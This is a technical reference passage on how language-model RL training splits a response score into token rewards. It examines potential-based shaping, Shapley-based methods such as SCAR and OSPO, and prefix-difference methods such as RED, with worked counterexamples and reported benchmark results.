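Developers turn a score into token rewards to speed up training, but they want to end with the same policy that the original score would produce. Policy invariance means that changing the rewards doesn't change the best policy. Papers on token credit often claim this property and cite a 1999 theorem about potential-based shaping. The theorem covers prefix differences but not Shapley credit, which can push training towards a lower-scoring response even though the credits add up correctly.

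### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, but badly chosen rewards can teach it the wrong behaviour. In one early experiment, a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for driving towards its goal, received no penalty for driving away, and ended up riding in circles. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a simplified version. Each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this indefinitely.

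The slides explain a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and pays the learner for changes in it:

extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Language-model training usually sets it to 1, so the extra reward is the change in potential. A fall in potential then cancels the reward from an earlier rise of the same size.

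The proof is short when γ is 1. The extra rewards from any state s to the end of the episode add up to Φ(end) − Φ(s), because the potentials in between cancel. If Φ(end) is zero, this sum is −Φ(s), which doesn't depend on the token the policy chooses next. It therefore shifts the future total of every choice in s by the same amount, and the best choice stays the best. This holds in every state, so the best policy doesn't change.

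Setting the last potential to zero matters because different responses end in different states. If Φ counted exclamation marks and kept its value at the end, the policy would earn a point for each one. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits a 2017 paper by Grzes with this fix for tasks that end.

The first section used the same construction, with a function h as the potential, to show that raters' comparisons can't determine token credits. So a developer can choose among token credits that fit the comparisons equally well without changing the best policy.

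Conversely, according to the abstract of *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping and positive linear rescaling may lead to suboptimal policies, unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

### What equal totals guarantee

Many papers rely on a simpler argument that doesn't need a potential. Suppose a rule divides the score of every response into credits that add up to the sequence score minus the score of the empty response. Without discounting, a policy's expected total reward is then its expected sequence score minus the score of the empty response. For a given prompt, the empty response's score is the same for all policies, so the split doesn't change how any two policies rank. A KL penalty doesn't affect the argument, because it is the same before and after the split.

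The proof uses only the efficiency axiom, so it applies even to a rule that breaks symmetry, linearity and the null player axiom. It would apply, for example, to a rule that assigns the whole score to the third token of every response, whatever that token is. It doesn't apply to leave-one-out credit, which satisfies those three axioms but not efficiency, as the three-sentence example showed earlier.

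The argument fails when rewards are discounted. With γ at 0.99, a point given 50 tokens earlier counts 1.65 times as much, so a policy could gain by moving the high-scoring parts of a response earlier, even if the split keeps the total the same. The factor γ in the potential-based formula corrects for this.

A more serious limit is that the argument compares complete policies by their total reward, but most training algorithms update a token using only its reward-to-go, which leaves out earlier rewards. Leaving them out is normally safe. Each token's update is multiplied by a number, and raising the probability of one token lowers the others, so if all the possible tokens in a state had the same multiplier, their updates would cancel on average. Rewards already received add the same amount to each of those multipliers, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the average update.

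Shapley credit doesn't meet this condition, since an earlier token's credit can depend on the tokens that come later.

### A two-token counterexample

The following example is this reference's own derivation and doesn't come from the papers discussed here. A response has two tokens. The first is always a, and the policy then picks b or c. It may help to think of a as the set-up of a joke, b as its punchline and c as a compliment. The set-up and the punchline are worthless apart, while the compliment is worth the same with or without the set-up:

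- v(a) = 0, v(b) = 0 and v(ab) = 2
- v(c) = 1.5 and v(ac) = 1.5

The policy should learn to write b after a, because ab scores 2 and ac scores 1.5. Shapley credit gives each token in ab 1 point, because adding either one second completes the joke. In ac, it gives 0 to a and 1.5 to c. The reward-to-go at the second token is therefore 1 for b and 1.5 for c, so training raises the probability of c.

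| How the rule splits the score | Credits in ab | Credits in ac | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0, 2 | 0, 1.5 | b |
| Uniform | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 | b |
| Prefix difference | 0, 2 | 0, 1.5 | b |
| Shapley | 1, 1 | 0, 1.5 | c |
| SCAR with α = 0.8 | 0.8, 1.2 | 0, 1.5 | c |

The Shapley credits still add up to 2 and 1.5, so ab has the higher total reward. But choosing b also raises the credit of a from 0 to 1, and the update for the second token doesn't count that increase. If the policy picks b with probability p, its average update towards b is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards-to-go. That difference is +0.5 with the true scores and −0.5 with the Shapley credits, so the Shapley update is the same size but moves the policy away from b, the better choice. A value function doesn't help, because it subtracts the same prediction from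 both rewards-to-go and leaves their difference unchanged.

When a response consists of span a followed by span b, the Shapley credit of b is half of v(b) + v(ab) − v(a). Since v(a) is the same for every choice of b, training ranks the candidates for b by v(b) + v(ab), which gives the score of b alone as much weight as the score of the full response. If a sentence earns a bonus only together with three earlier sentences, it gets a quarter of the bonus, and the other three quarters go to those sentences, which are already written.

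The same thing happens with redundant text, as in the three-sentence example. Suppose the policy has given the correct answer A, which scores 6, and can finish by either repeating the answer (B) or adding the caveat (C). The repetition leaves the score at 6, while the caveat raises it to 8. But the Shapley credits are 3 for the repetition and 1 for the caveat, so training favors the repetition. Those 3 points are half of the 6 that the first statement of the answer would otherwise receive.

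SCAR distributes a fraction α of the score as Shapley credits and gives the rest at the end, which reduces the problem. In both examples, the model learns the right choice if α is below one half. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 and 1.

The uniform split makes the right choice in the table because both responses have the same length. When lengths differ, it has a similar flaw. Suppose the policy has written one sentence and can finish with one more, for a score of 2, or with three more, for a score of 1.6. The uniform split gives each sentence 1 in the short response and 0.4 in the long one. The reward-to-go after the first sentence is then 1 for the short ending and 1.2 for the long ending, so training favors the longer, worse response. This may help explain why, in the SCAR tests, the uniform split did worse than a final reward on only one task, instructions, which was also the only task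 where the length could vary widely, from 8 to 256 tokens.

An algorithm that multiplies every token's update by the total reward, as GRPO does, makes the right choice in all these cases. But it uses only the total, so dividing the score makes no difference to it.

### What SCAR's proof covers

Cao and colleagues prove in an appendix that SCAR leaves the best policy unchanged. They note that the theorem on potential-based shaping requires them to express the difference between SCAR's rewards and the ordinary ones as a difference of potentials. They write out the difference in reward for each token but never give a potential. Instead, they sum these differences over a response, use efficiency to show that the sum is zero, and conclude that every policy has the same expected total under both kinds of reward.

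This is the equal-totals argument, and it is correct. In the two-token case, it guarantees that always writing ab remains the best policy under Shapley rewards. It doesn't guarantee that PPO will find that policy, and training in the example goes wrong because PPO updates the second token without counting the credit given to the first.

No potential can account for the difference. The potential after a would have to equal the credit of a, up to a constant. That credit is 1 if b follows and 0 if c follows, but the state after a is the same in both cases, and a potential has only one value per state.

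Forbes and colleagues allow potentials that depend on more than the state. Their theorem comes closest to proving that SCAR with α = 1 preserves the best policy, but Shapley credit violates one of its assumptions. The theorem shows that a designer can add almost any extra rewards during an episode without changing the best policy, provided that the last step subtracts their sum. SCAR with α = 1 has exactly this form. Compared with ordinary training, it gives credits along the way and reduces the final reward by the same amount. But the theorem assumes that the extra rewards are "future-agnostic", meaning that a reward doesn't depend on actions taken after it. Shapley credit violates this assumption, as does a well-known method that Forbes and colleagues name, in which a state's reward depends on how much the agent's later actions can influence.

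The same problem arose in earlier work on reward shaping. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert arbitrary rewards into a potential-based form. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the conversion keeps only the first action of an episode optimal, and later actions may be wrong. Efficient credits have the same limitation. Because they sum to the whole score, the reward-to-go at the first token equals that score, and errors can begin only at the second token.

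One remedy is to shrink the shaping rewards during training. Behboudian and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does this, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes it as guaranteeing invariance by the end. In SCAR, this would mean gradually lowering α to zero. The credits could still help early on, when the value function is poor, and the last updates would use only the true score.

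The second remedy changes how coalitions treat missing actions. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace a missing action with another sampled from the policy. If the replacement leads to a different state, they also resample the actions that follow, so they never keep later actions whose context has changed. In the two-token case, resampling the first token always gives a, so a gets zero credit. The second token gets its score minus the policy's average score. If b and c are equally likely, that average is 1.75, so b gets +0.25 and c gets −0.25, and training correctly favors b. Li and colleagues state that their credits preserve the best policy in general. They tested the method on small decision problems designed to separate skill from luck, where it learned from fewer samples than earlier methods. For text, it would require many sampled continuations.

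We don't know how often the problem changes the outcome of real training. Shapley credit doesn't cause it when the score has no interactions, because earlier credits then don't depend on later text. On all three of its tasks, SCAR reached a higher average reward than training with a final reward, so the distortion didn't outweigh the benefits there. Repeating those runs with α falling to zero would give a better idea of how large the distortion is.

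### RED: paying for each rise in the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RED*, short for reward redistribution, give each token its prefix difference. A reward model computes an internal representation at every token, but normally only the last one goes through the final layer that produces a score. Li and colleagues apply that layer at every token, which gives a score for each prefix, the part of the response written so far. The credit of token t is:

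R(prompt, tokens up to t) − R(prompt, tokens up to t − 1)

One pass of the reward model is enough for the whole response, whereas SCAR needs many. The sum of the credits adds and subtracts each intermediate prefix score once, so only the scores of the full response and the prompt alone remain. The prompt's score doesn't depend on the response, so it can't affect which policy is best.

Prefix differences also satisfy the stronger condition because they are potential-based shaping, with the prefix score as the potential, set to zero for the complete response. In the two-token case, b gets 2 and c gets 1.5, so training correctly favors b. In the other example, after the correct answer, the repetition gets 0 and the caveat gets 2, so training correctly favors the caveat.

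The rewards that Li and colleagues define depend only on a state and an action, which makes them safe for algorithms that use the reward-to-go. Li and colleagues call these rewards non-Markovian, or dependent on more than the current state and action, because each one also uses the previous prefix. But that prefix is the state in which the policy chose the token.

Every efficient rule whose credits ignore later text is a prefix difference of some function. Let g be the sum of the credits up to a given point. If no credit depends on later text, g depends only on the prefix, and each credit is the change in g when its token is added. Because the rule is efficient, g for the complete response equals the sequence score measured relative to the empty response. Developers who want this kind of safety can only choose g. RED uses the reward model's score of the prefix, and log-ratio credit, which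 a later section covers, is equivalent to another choice of g.

Prefix differences give up symmetry because, as the first section showed, they credit only the first of A and B, although the two are interchangeable. This is right for training, because by the time the policy chose B, stating the answer could no longer raise the score. An auditor might still call it unfair to B.

A poor choice of g can still slow training. In the sample summary from Huang and colleagues, the reward model's score jumped at the end token, so RED would give a large reward for stopping. But the earlier tokens would have lost an equal amount, so the total would still be right. With Shapley credit, errors in scoring fragments can change which token the model learns to favor.

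Li and colleagues tested RED with three base models of seven or eight billion parameters. The tasks included answering questions from Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, and summarizing Reddit posts. They measured the average reward and asked GPT-4 to compare each trained model's outputs with those of the starting model. The last two columns below give the trained model's wins minus losses in GPT-4's judgment, in percentage points.

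| Task | Base model | Reward, PPO | Reward, PPO with RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Nectar | LLaMA 3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar | Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries | LLaMA 3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

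RED raised the reward in all six rows and the margin in GPT-4's judgments in four. GPT-4's percentages are all whole or half points, which suggests about 200 comparisons each, too few for differences of a few points to be meaningful. The large gain on Nectar with LLaMA is hard to attribute to chance in the judging, but with LLaMA 3 the reward rose by 1.66 and the margin hardly changed.

Attention-based credit earned a lower average reward than ordinary PPO in all four comparisons. On Nectar with LLaMA, it averaged −0.428, against 1.455 for PPO. Its GPT-4 margin was also lower in three of the four, but on summaries with LLaMA it was higher, at 21.5 points against 15.0. Li and colleagues think that attention weights don't reflect what the reward model scores highly. Another possible cause of the lower rewards is that each token's credit depends on later text, since both the final score and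 the token's share of it can change with every token that follows.

They also tested how accurate the split has to be. They added random noise to the reward of every token but the last, with a standard deviation as large as that of the token rewards, and subtracted the sum of the noise from the last reward. RED still did better than a single final reward, and they conclude that even an imperfect redistribution can work well. For random noise, this fits the theory, because the noise averages to zero whichever token the policy picks. The errors in the two-token example always favor c, so the noise test doesn't show that training would tolerate them.

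The third task had two goals. One reward model scored helpfulness, another scored harm as a cost, and RED split each score separately. Prefix differences are linear, so combining the scores first would have given the same credits. In three of the comparisons, training maximized half of the helpfulness score minus half of the cost, apart from the KL penalty. The published averages give these values for that combined score:

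| Algorithm and base model | Without RED | With RED |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, LLaMA | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| RLOO, LLaMA | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| PPO, LLaMA 3 | 7.66 | 7.50 |

RED lowered the combined score in two of the three cases. The RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) run compared each response's score with the average score of other responses to the same prompt. In that run, RED raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27, but the cost score also rose from 0.85 to 2.05, and the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. A guarantee about the best policy can't prevent this, because practical training stops before reaching it, and the split affects where training stops.

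### Can any rule make the best choice pay?

Doron-Arad and Mossel's proof that fair credit can give a creator bad incentives, mentioned in the first section, seems to rule out RED's success. The proof covers rules that can depend on alternatives the creator didn't choose, so it applies to more than the Shapley value.

In this model, a creator picks one of several ways to produce a piece of work. Each way x has a game v(S, x), which gives the value that the contributors in S provide. Values and credits are never negative, and adding a contributor never lowers the value. A credit rule takes as input the games for all the alternatives, including the chosen one. The null player axiom applies only to people who contribute nothing under any alternative.

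They also replace linearity with a weaker axiom, submodularity. Any two value functions define two more, one that takes the larger value at every point and one that takes the smaller. Submodularity requires that the credits under these two add up to no more than the credits under the original pair. A linear rule always gives equal totals, because the larger and smaller values at each point have the same sum as the original values.

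According to the theorem, no rule that satisfies efficiency, the null player axiom and submodularity can guarantee that the creator earns the most by choosing the version with the highest total value.

First, the rule must ignore the alternatives. We can split v into one part that contains only the values for the chosen version and another that contains only the values for the others. The second part has a total of zero for the chosen version, so by efficiency its credits sum to zero, and because they are non-negative, each is zero. At every point at least one of the two parts is zero, so the larger value is v and the smaller is zero. By submodularity, no credit under v exceeds the corresponding credit under the first part alone. Both sets of credits have the same sum, so they are equal.

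Second, Doron-Arad and Mossel apply this to the example from the first section, where the creator chooses between a poor version that is entirely her own work and a valuable one that is entirely somebody else's. A rule that ignores the alternatives must give her nothing for the valuable version, so she chooses the poor one.

To avoid this, they give up both submodularity and linearity. They propose the equal split described in the first section, extended to everyone who contributes under at least one alternative. The number of such people doesn't depend on the creator's choice, so she gets a fixed fraction of the total credit and does best by maximizing that total. They compare this to a citation list, which acknowledges earlier work without weighing it. For a language model, it would mean giving every token the same fixed fraction of the sequence score, so the credit would no longer distinguish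 one token from another.

The second step of the proof assumes that the value of the other person's work, taken alone, depends on the creator's choice. It is worth 1 if she picks one version and 0 if she picks another. This makes sense for human authors, since a programmer who switches to a different library changes whose work has value. In a response, the creator is the token that the policy is choosing, and the other contributors are the tokens before it. When value is measured by masking text, the value of the earlier tokens alone is their score with the new token absent, so it can't depend on what the new token would have been.

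With this restriction, prefix differences avoid the impossibility. The credit for a new token is the score with it minus the score without it. The score without it is the same for every candidate, so the token with the highest credit also gives the highest score. Prefix differences also satisfy efficiency, the null player axiom and linearity. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that their theorem also applies to chronological credit, which is assigned to contributors in the order they arrived. This is true in their model, where the value of earlier work can change with the creator's choice, but it isn't true for prefixes of a text.

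Shapley credit still fails under the restriction. In the two-token example, scores are non-negative and never fall when a token is added, and v(a) is 0 whichever token comes next, yet c receives more credit than b. Unlike prefix differences, the Shapley value satisfies symmetry, which causes the failure here by giving half the value of the joke to a set-up that the policy had already written.

### What is left for token credit to do

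Dividing the total score may seem unnecessary if the total is enough to define the goal. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. They suppose that every token has a true but unknown reward that depends only on the token and the text before it, and that these rewards add up to the sequence score. They then prove that training on the sequence score alone gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient, meaning that the average update is the same as it would be with the true token rewards.

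The proof relies on the same cancellation that justifies the reward-to-go. Giving a token the whole sequence score instead of its reward-to-go adds the rewards of the tokens before it. Those rewards were already fixed when the policy chose the token, so they don't change the average update. GRPO, RLOO and similar methods therefore don't move the policy in the wrong direction on average, even though they give every token in a response the same score.

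Any score can be written as a sum of token rewards, for instance with zeros everywhere except at the last token, so the assumption about true token rewards doesn't restrict the score. It does exclude credit that depends on later text, including Shapley credit.

An update that is correct on average can still require many samples. Suppose a response has 100 tokens and each one independently raises or lowers the score by 1 with equal probability. Multiplying a token's update by the whole score mixes its own effect of 1 with the sum of 99 other effects, which has a standard deviation of about 10. Averaging over roughly 100 responses reduces this noise to the size of the effect. If the rewards are prefix differences, only later tokens add noise, which halves the variance on average. Using the difference between correct predictions of the score before and after each token would remove all the noise.

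He and colleagues derive a signal of this last kind:

expected score given the text up to and including token t − expected score given the text before token t

This is a prefix difference in which g is the expected final score. They call it near-optimal for reducing variance because they simplify the formula for the exact optimum by treating two quantities as independent. The choice also agrees with the older theory of shaping. Klassen notes that using the best achievable future reward as the potential would make learning easy, because no state would have any future reward left to predict.

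GRPO and RLOO subtract a single baseline, corresponding to the expected score before the first token, from the score of the whole response. If the policy makes a fatal error halfway through a proof, every later token gets the same penalty as the error, because the score is still compared with the expected score at the start. Over many samples these penalties cancel, because all continuations after the error receive them. A baseline that follows the expected score through the response puts the penalty on the token that made the expected score drop.

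The expected score is difficult to estimate. PPO trains a value function to predict it. He and colleagues propose Token-Reinforced Policy Optimization (TRePO), which samples several complete continuations from selected points in the response, averages their scores, and interpolates between those points. This avoids a second network but requires generating much more text. He and colleagues expect PPO and TRePO to do better than GRPO on tasks where some intermediate states are much more promising than others, provided the value function starts out accurate enough or the policy generates enough samples.

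Li and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the true advantage of every token unchanged, so adding RED to PPO would change nothing if the value function were perfect. When the value function is inaccurate, the prefix scores help it in the same way as starting each of its predictions at the reward model's score for the text so far. Any gain in the results above should therefore come from RED compensating for an inaccurate value function during training.

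RLOO has no value function. In the form He and colleagues give, it uses only each response's total score minus the average score of other responses to the same prompt. RED lowers all of those totals by the same constant, so it should make no difference. On summaries with LLaMA, the average reward barely changed, from 0.202 to 0.205. On Nectar it rose from −0.079 to 0.253, so either that implementation also uses the token rewards individually or its results vary by about that much between runs.

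## OSPO and SSVPO: phrases and steps whose order matters

Shapley credit averages over every possible order of the spans, while prefix differences use only the order in which the policy wrote them. Two methods from 2026 are meant to fall between these. OSPO (Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization) divides the score of a search query among its phrases, and SSVPO (Sequential Shapley Value Policy Optimization) divides the credit for a mathematical solution among its steps.

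### The case against symmetry

In the three-sentence example, the symmetry axiom gives A and B equal credit because swapping one for the other never changes a score. But the policy had already written A when it wrote B. If A had stated a different answer, B would probably have repeated it, but B could not have affected A. The coalition values omit this influence because they measure only the worth of each set of sentences once the sentences exist.

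In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) object to symmetry. They study models that make predictions from data such as census records, where two features often carry the same information. Symmetry requires the Shapley value to split the credit equally between those features. They argue that an analyst who knows that one feature causes the other might prefer to give all the credit to the cause.

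In their census experiment, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and divided its accuracy among twelve features. Sex got a relatively small Shapley credit. When they counted only the orders in which age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features, which include marital status and education, sex got the largest credit, roughly 3% of the accuracy, because it helps to predict several of the later features. Both sets of credits have the same total, but an auditor checking for sex discrimination could easily reach different conclusions from them.

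The restriction can also be reversed. Putting causes first explains a prediction by its root causes, while putting effects first explains it by its immediate causes. In the three-sentence example, the repetition (B) gets no credit if A must arrive first, and the original answer (A) gets no credit if B must arrive first. An auditor might use either order, but only putting causes first makes sense for training.

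### Three ways to restrict the orders

The Owen value, which SCAR computes, keeps the members of a group together. Suppose there are m groups and span i belongs to a group of b spans. Let H be the union of h whole groups other than i's, and let T be a set of t other spans from i's own group. Then:

Owen credit of i = Σ (h! (m − h − 1)! / m!) × (t! (b − t − 1)! / b!) × (v(H ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ T)), summed over all such H and T

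The first fraction is the share of group orders in which exactly the groups in H come before i's group. The second is the corresponding share for orders of the members within i's group. The members' credits add up to the Shapley credit that their group would get as a single player. For A and B, that total is 7 points.

This suits text with natural units, such as phrases inside sentences. It doesn't deal with dependence, though, because the groups can be added in any order, as can the members within each group. It also doesn't avoid gaps in the text. If A, B and C each form their own group, the calculation still requires the score of A and C without B.

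Precedence constraints do account for dependence. In 1992 Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern studied games in which some players can join only after certain others, so a coalition is allowed only if it contains everyone its members depend on. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) explains that the usual symmetry axiom can't apply to such games, because it requires every subset of players to be an allowed coalition. Faigle and Kern replaced it with an axiom about a player's hierarchical strength in a coalition, which is the share of permitted orders in which that player arrives last among the coalition's members.

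The new axiom, hierarchical strength, divides a unanimity game's single point in proportion to how often each player is the last of the set to arrive across the allowed orders. In the three-sentence example, C and A together earn a bonus of 2. If A must arrive before B, three orders remain, and C comes after A in two of them, so C gets 1.33 of the bonus and A gets 0.67. When all orders are allowed, every member is equally likely to come last, which gives the equal shares of the Shapley value. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) reports that hierarchical strength, efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom determine exactly one rule. Replacing hierarchical strength with a weaker symmetry axiom would allow more than one rule.

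*Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) describes how to get the same credits by averaging marginal contributions over the permitted orders. In its example, player 1 has one kind of glove, players 2 and 3 have the other, and a coalition earns a point if it can make a pair. If player 2 may not come first, four orders remain, and players 1, 2 and 3 get credits of ½, ¼ and ¼. The paper also derives another rule for restricted games that gives different credits, so restricting the coalitions doesn't by itself determine how to divide the score.

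A similar restriction helps with the problem in the first section, where the credits depended on how the reward model scored a caveat with no answer beside it. Suppose C, the caveat, may not come first. The four remaining orders give A, B and C credits of 3, 3 and 2, whether the caveat alone would score 0, −1 or anything else, because none of those orders uses that score. Precedence constraints can therefore remove the need to score some of the fragments that a reward model scores least reliably.

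Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley values allow any probability distribution over the orders, so they are the same as the random-order values introduced earlier. A precedence-constrained value is the special case in which every permitted order is equally probable. Choosing the distribution lets analysts use partial knowledge, for instance by requiring one feature to come first and leaving the rest unrestricted.

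With text, someone must decide which spans depend on which. If every sentence depends on all earlier ones, only one order is allowed and the result is the prefix difference. If B and C each depend on A but not on each other, two orders are allowed, and in this example they also give 6, 0 and 2. Allowing more orders brings back the training problem from the previous section, because an earlier sentence's credit can again depend on what the policy writes later.

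### OSPO: credit from neighboring phrases

Nath and colleagues developed OSPO for product search. A customer types a request, and a language model rewrites it as a more detailed query. A retriever then converts the query into a vector and finds the products whose vectors are closest. The sequence score is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which is 1 when the relevant products are at the top of the results and falls as they move down.

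This setting avoids much of SCAR's difficulty with fragments. Real queries in the ESCI dataset of Amazon searches average about 3.8 words, so a phrase such as "blue midi dress" is a normal input for the retriever. Scoring such a phrase takes about 4 milliseconds. The phrases come from automatic parsing, which sometimes produces scraps like "a step" or "- wash".

For each request, the policy writes eight queries, and software splits each query into phrases, typically five to eight. OSPO then scores runs of up to eight consecutive phrases. It adds each phrase to every run that the phrase could extend at either end, including the empty run, and measures how much the score rises. The phrase's credit is the unweighted average of these increases.

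Nath and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "blue midi dress", "summer wedding" and "elegant style". Suppose the first phrase alone scores 0.6, the first two together score 0.85 and all three score 0.82. Then adding "summer wedding" raises the score by 0.25, and adding "elegant style" lowers it by 0.03.

The empty run counts as a coalition with a score of zero. Applied to the three-sentence example, with sentences in place of phrases, the rule gives these credits:

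| Sentence | What it adds to each run it can extend | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to nothing, 0 to B, 0 to BC | 2 |
| B | 6 to nothing, 0 to A, 8 to C | 4.67 |
| C | 0 to nothing, 2 to B, 2 to AB | 1.33 |

The repetition, B, gets more than twice as much credit as the original answer, A, although the two have the same effect in every coalition. This breaks symmetry in the opposite direction from the one Frye and colleagues' argument supports. It happens because B is in the middle. Adding B to A and C would not raise the score, but A and C aren't neighbors, so B's average leaves out that comparison. A is at the edge, so its average includes the equivalent comparison, in which adding A to B and C doesn't raise the score.

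Moving the caveat confirms this. If the order is A, C, B and all the coalition values stay the same, A and B each get 4.67 and C still gets 1.33. A's credit more than doubles because a different sentence is now next to it.

The credits in this second arrangement sum to 10.67, although the score is still 8. In the original order, they add up to 8 only by coincidence. For any three spans in the order A, B, C, their sum is:

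(2v(ABC) + v(AB) + v(BC) − v(B)) / 3

This equals v(ABC) only if A adds as much to B alone as it adds to B and C together. This condition holds in the original order, where A adds nothing in either case. Nath and colleagues say their credits satisfy efficiency, but the formula they use doesn't guarantee it.

OSPO's rule is also not the Owen value, despite the name. Owen's rule restricts the orders in which players can arrive, and the weight of each coalition follows from those orders. OSPO instead restricts which coalitions are allowed and weights them equally. If it allowed all coalitions, it would give the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value. *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) develops a rule for games with forbidden coalitions that does give the ordinary Shapley value when no coalition is forbidden.

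An efficient rule could use the same scores as OSPO but average each span's increase over the orders in which each new span touches the ones already present. For three sentences there are four such orders, and they give credits of 1.5, 5 and 1.5. Credits under this rule always sum to the full score because the increases in each order do. However, the middle sentence still has an advantage, so the rule does not make the credits fairer to A.

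### From phrase credits to token updates

OSPO doesn't use these credits as rewards. It starts from GRPO's advantage for the whole response and redistributes it among the tokens. Each token takes the credit of the phrase that contains it. OSPO divides these token credits by their sum, so that they become shares that add up to 1, and then computes:

advantage of token t = T × share of token t × advantage of the response

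Here T is the number of tokens in the response. Because of the division, the shares sum to 1 whatever the original credits summed to, so the lack of efficiency matters less. But the division doesn't correct the proportions, so B's share is still larger than A's. It also violates linearity, as rescaling leave-one-out credits did.

The factor T prevents long responses from getting weaker updates. Without it, the tokens of a response with an advantage of 1 would have an average advantage of 0.1 if there were ten of them and 0.01 if there were a hundred. Nath and colleagues prove that with T included, the average token advantage equals the advantage of the response.

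The factor T cancels the dilution that OSPO's own shares introduce. It does not remove the length bias that other researchers had found in GRPO, although the OSPO paper says it does. That bias arises because GRPO's training objective averages over the tokens of each response, so every token of a long bad response gets a smaller push than a token of a short one. OSPO's objective, as written in the paper, contains the same average.

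Worse, when a response scores below average, multiplying a share by the advantage of the whole response gives the largest penalties to the phrases that helped most. Suppose a query has two one-token phrases that don't interact. The first is worth 10 points if it is strong and 2 if it is weak. The second is worth 2 points if it is useful and nothing if it is filler. If the group contains each combination once, the average score is 7.

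| Query | Score | Advantage under GRPO | OSPO advantage of the second phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, useful | 12 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Strong, filler | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Weak, useful | 4 | −3 | −3 |
| Weak, filler | 2 | −5 | 0 |

The table leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation, which affects every row equally. After a weak first phrase, the useful phrase raises the score from 2 to 4. Yet it gets −3 and the filler gets 0, so training moves the policy towards filler. GRPO gives the useful phrase −3 and the filler −5, which moves the policy towards the useful phrase. The credits here are exact and satisfy all four axioms, but the null player axiom contributes to the error because it gives the filler no share of the penalty.

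Nath and colleagues describe OSPO as potential-based shaping that preserves the best policy. Their proof covers only the average token advantage, which doesn't determine which token the policy learns to choose. The damage in this example may be temporary, because the policy also learns to start with the strong phrase, and once it always does, the useful second phrase gets a positive advantage. But early in training, many responses start badly.

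Dividing by the sum of the credits causes worse problems when the credits have mixed signs. In the earlier example, the answer was worth 6, the irrelevant sentence 0 and the rude remark −2, so their shares are 1.5, 0 and −0.5. If the response scores above average, training encourages the answer and discourages the remark, as it should. If the response scores below average, training does the opposite. If the remark were worth −8, the credits would sum to −2 and the shares would be −3, 0 and 4, so the errors would occur in above-average responses. When positive and negative credits almost cancel, their sum is close to zero and the shares become very large.

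Two variants of OSPO limit some of this. The first caps each token's advantage at two standard deviations, which controls extreme values but can't correct a wrong sign. The second replaces the credits with their ranks, counting from zero, so no share can be negative. The top token of a response then gets about twice the response's advantage. But the best phrase in a below-average response still gets the largest penalty.

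### How well OSPO works

In their main experiments, Nath and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with seven billion parameters on two datasets. ESCI contains real Amazon queries. The other dataset, from the clothing company H&M, has purchase histories but no queries, so they had Claude 3 Sonnet write the queries. The table gives the average NDCG on test queries. DPO, which a later section covers, trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

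| Method | ESCI | H&M |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.418 | 0.379 |
| DPO | 0.431 | 0.396 |
| OSPO, ranks | 0.485 | 0.399 |
| OSPO, capped | 0.495 | 0.403 |
| OSPO, proportional | 0.522 | 0.436 |

The proportional version of OSPO has the highest score in the table on both datasets. A 72-billion-parameter model without this training scored slightly higher on ESCI (0.543) but much lower on H&M (0.357). The GRPO baseline looks weak, however. On ESCI, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.439, more than the much larger model trained with GRPO.

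PPO is a more demanding comparison on H&M because its value function helps assign credit. With three-billion-parameter models, OSPO scored 0.422, PPO 0.403 and GRPO 0.385, while the same model before training scored 0.384. OSPO's lead over PPO is several times the reported error, but that error comes from repeating the evaluation three times and doesn't include variation between training runs.

Those differences may be large. In smaller experiments on ESCI that varied the maximum length of a run, a limit of 12 phrases gave an NDCG of 0.595 and a limit of 16 gave 0.764. Few queries have that many phrases, so the two limits should allow almost the same runs. On H&M queries, they allow an average of 40.4 and 40.5 runs. A gap of 0.17 between nearly identical settings suggests a lot of noise, although these experiments used small batches of queries and the main tests used many more.

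The same experiments produced the most striking evidence for using only neighboring phrases. The best setting reached 0.782, and the score fell to 0.113 when Nath and colleagues allowed coalitions with gaps. They attribute the drop mainly to incoherent text and noisy estimates. But the runs with gaps could evaluate only 8 or 16 coalitions per response, while the best run could evaluate up to 96.

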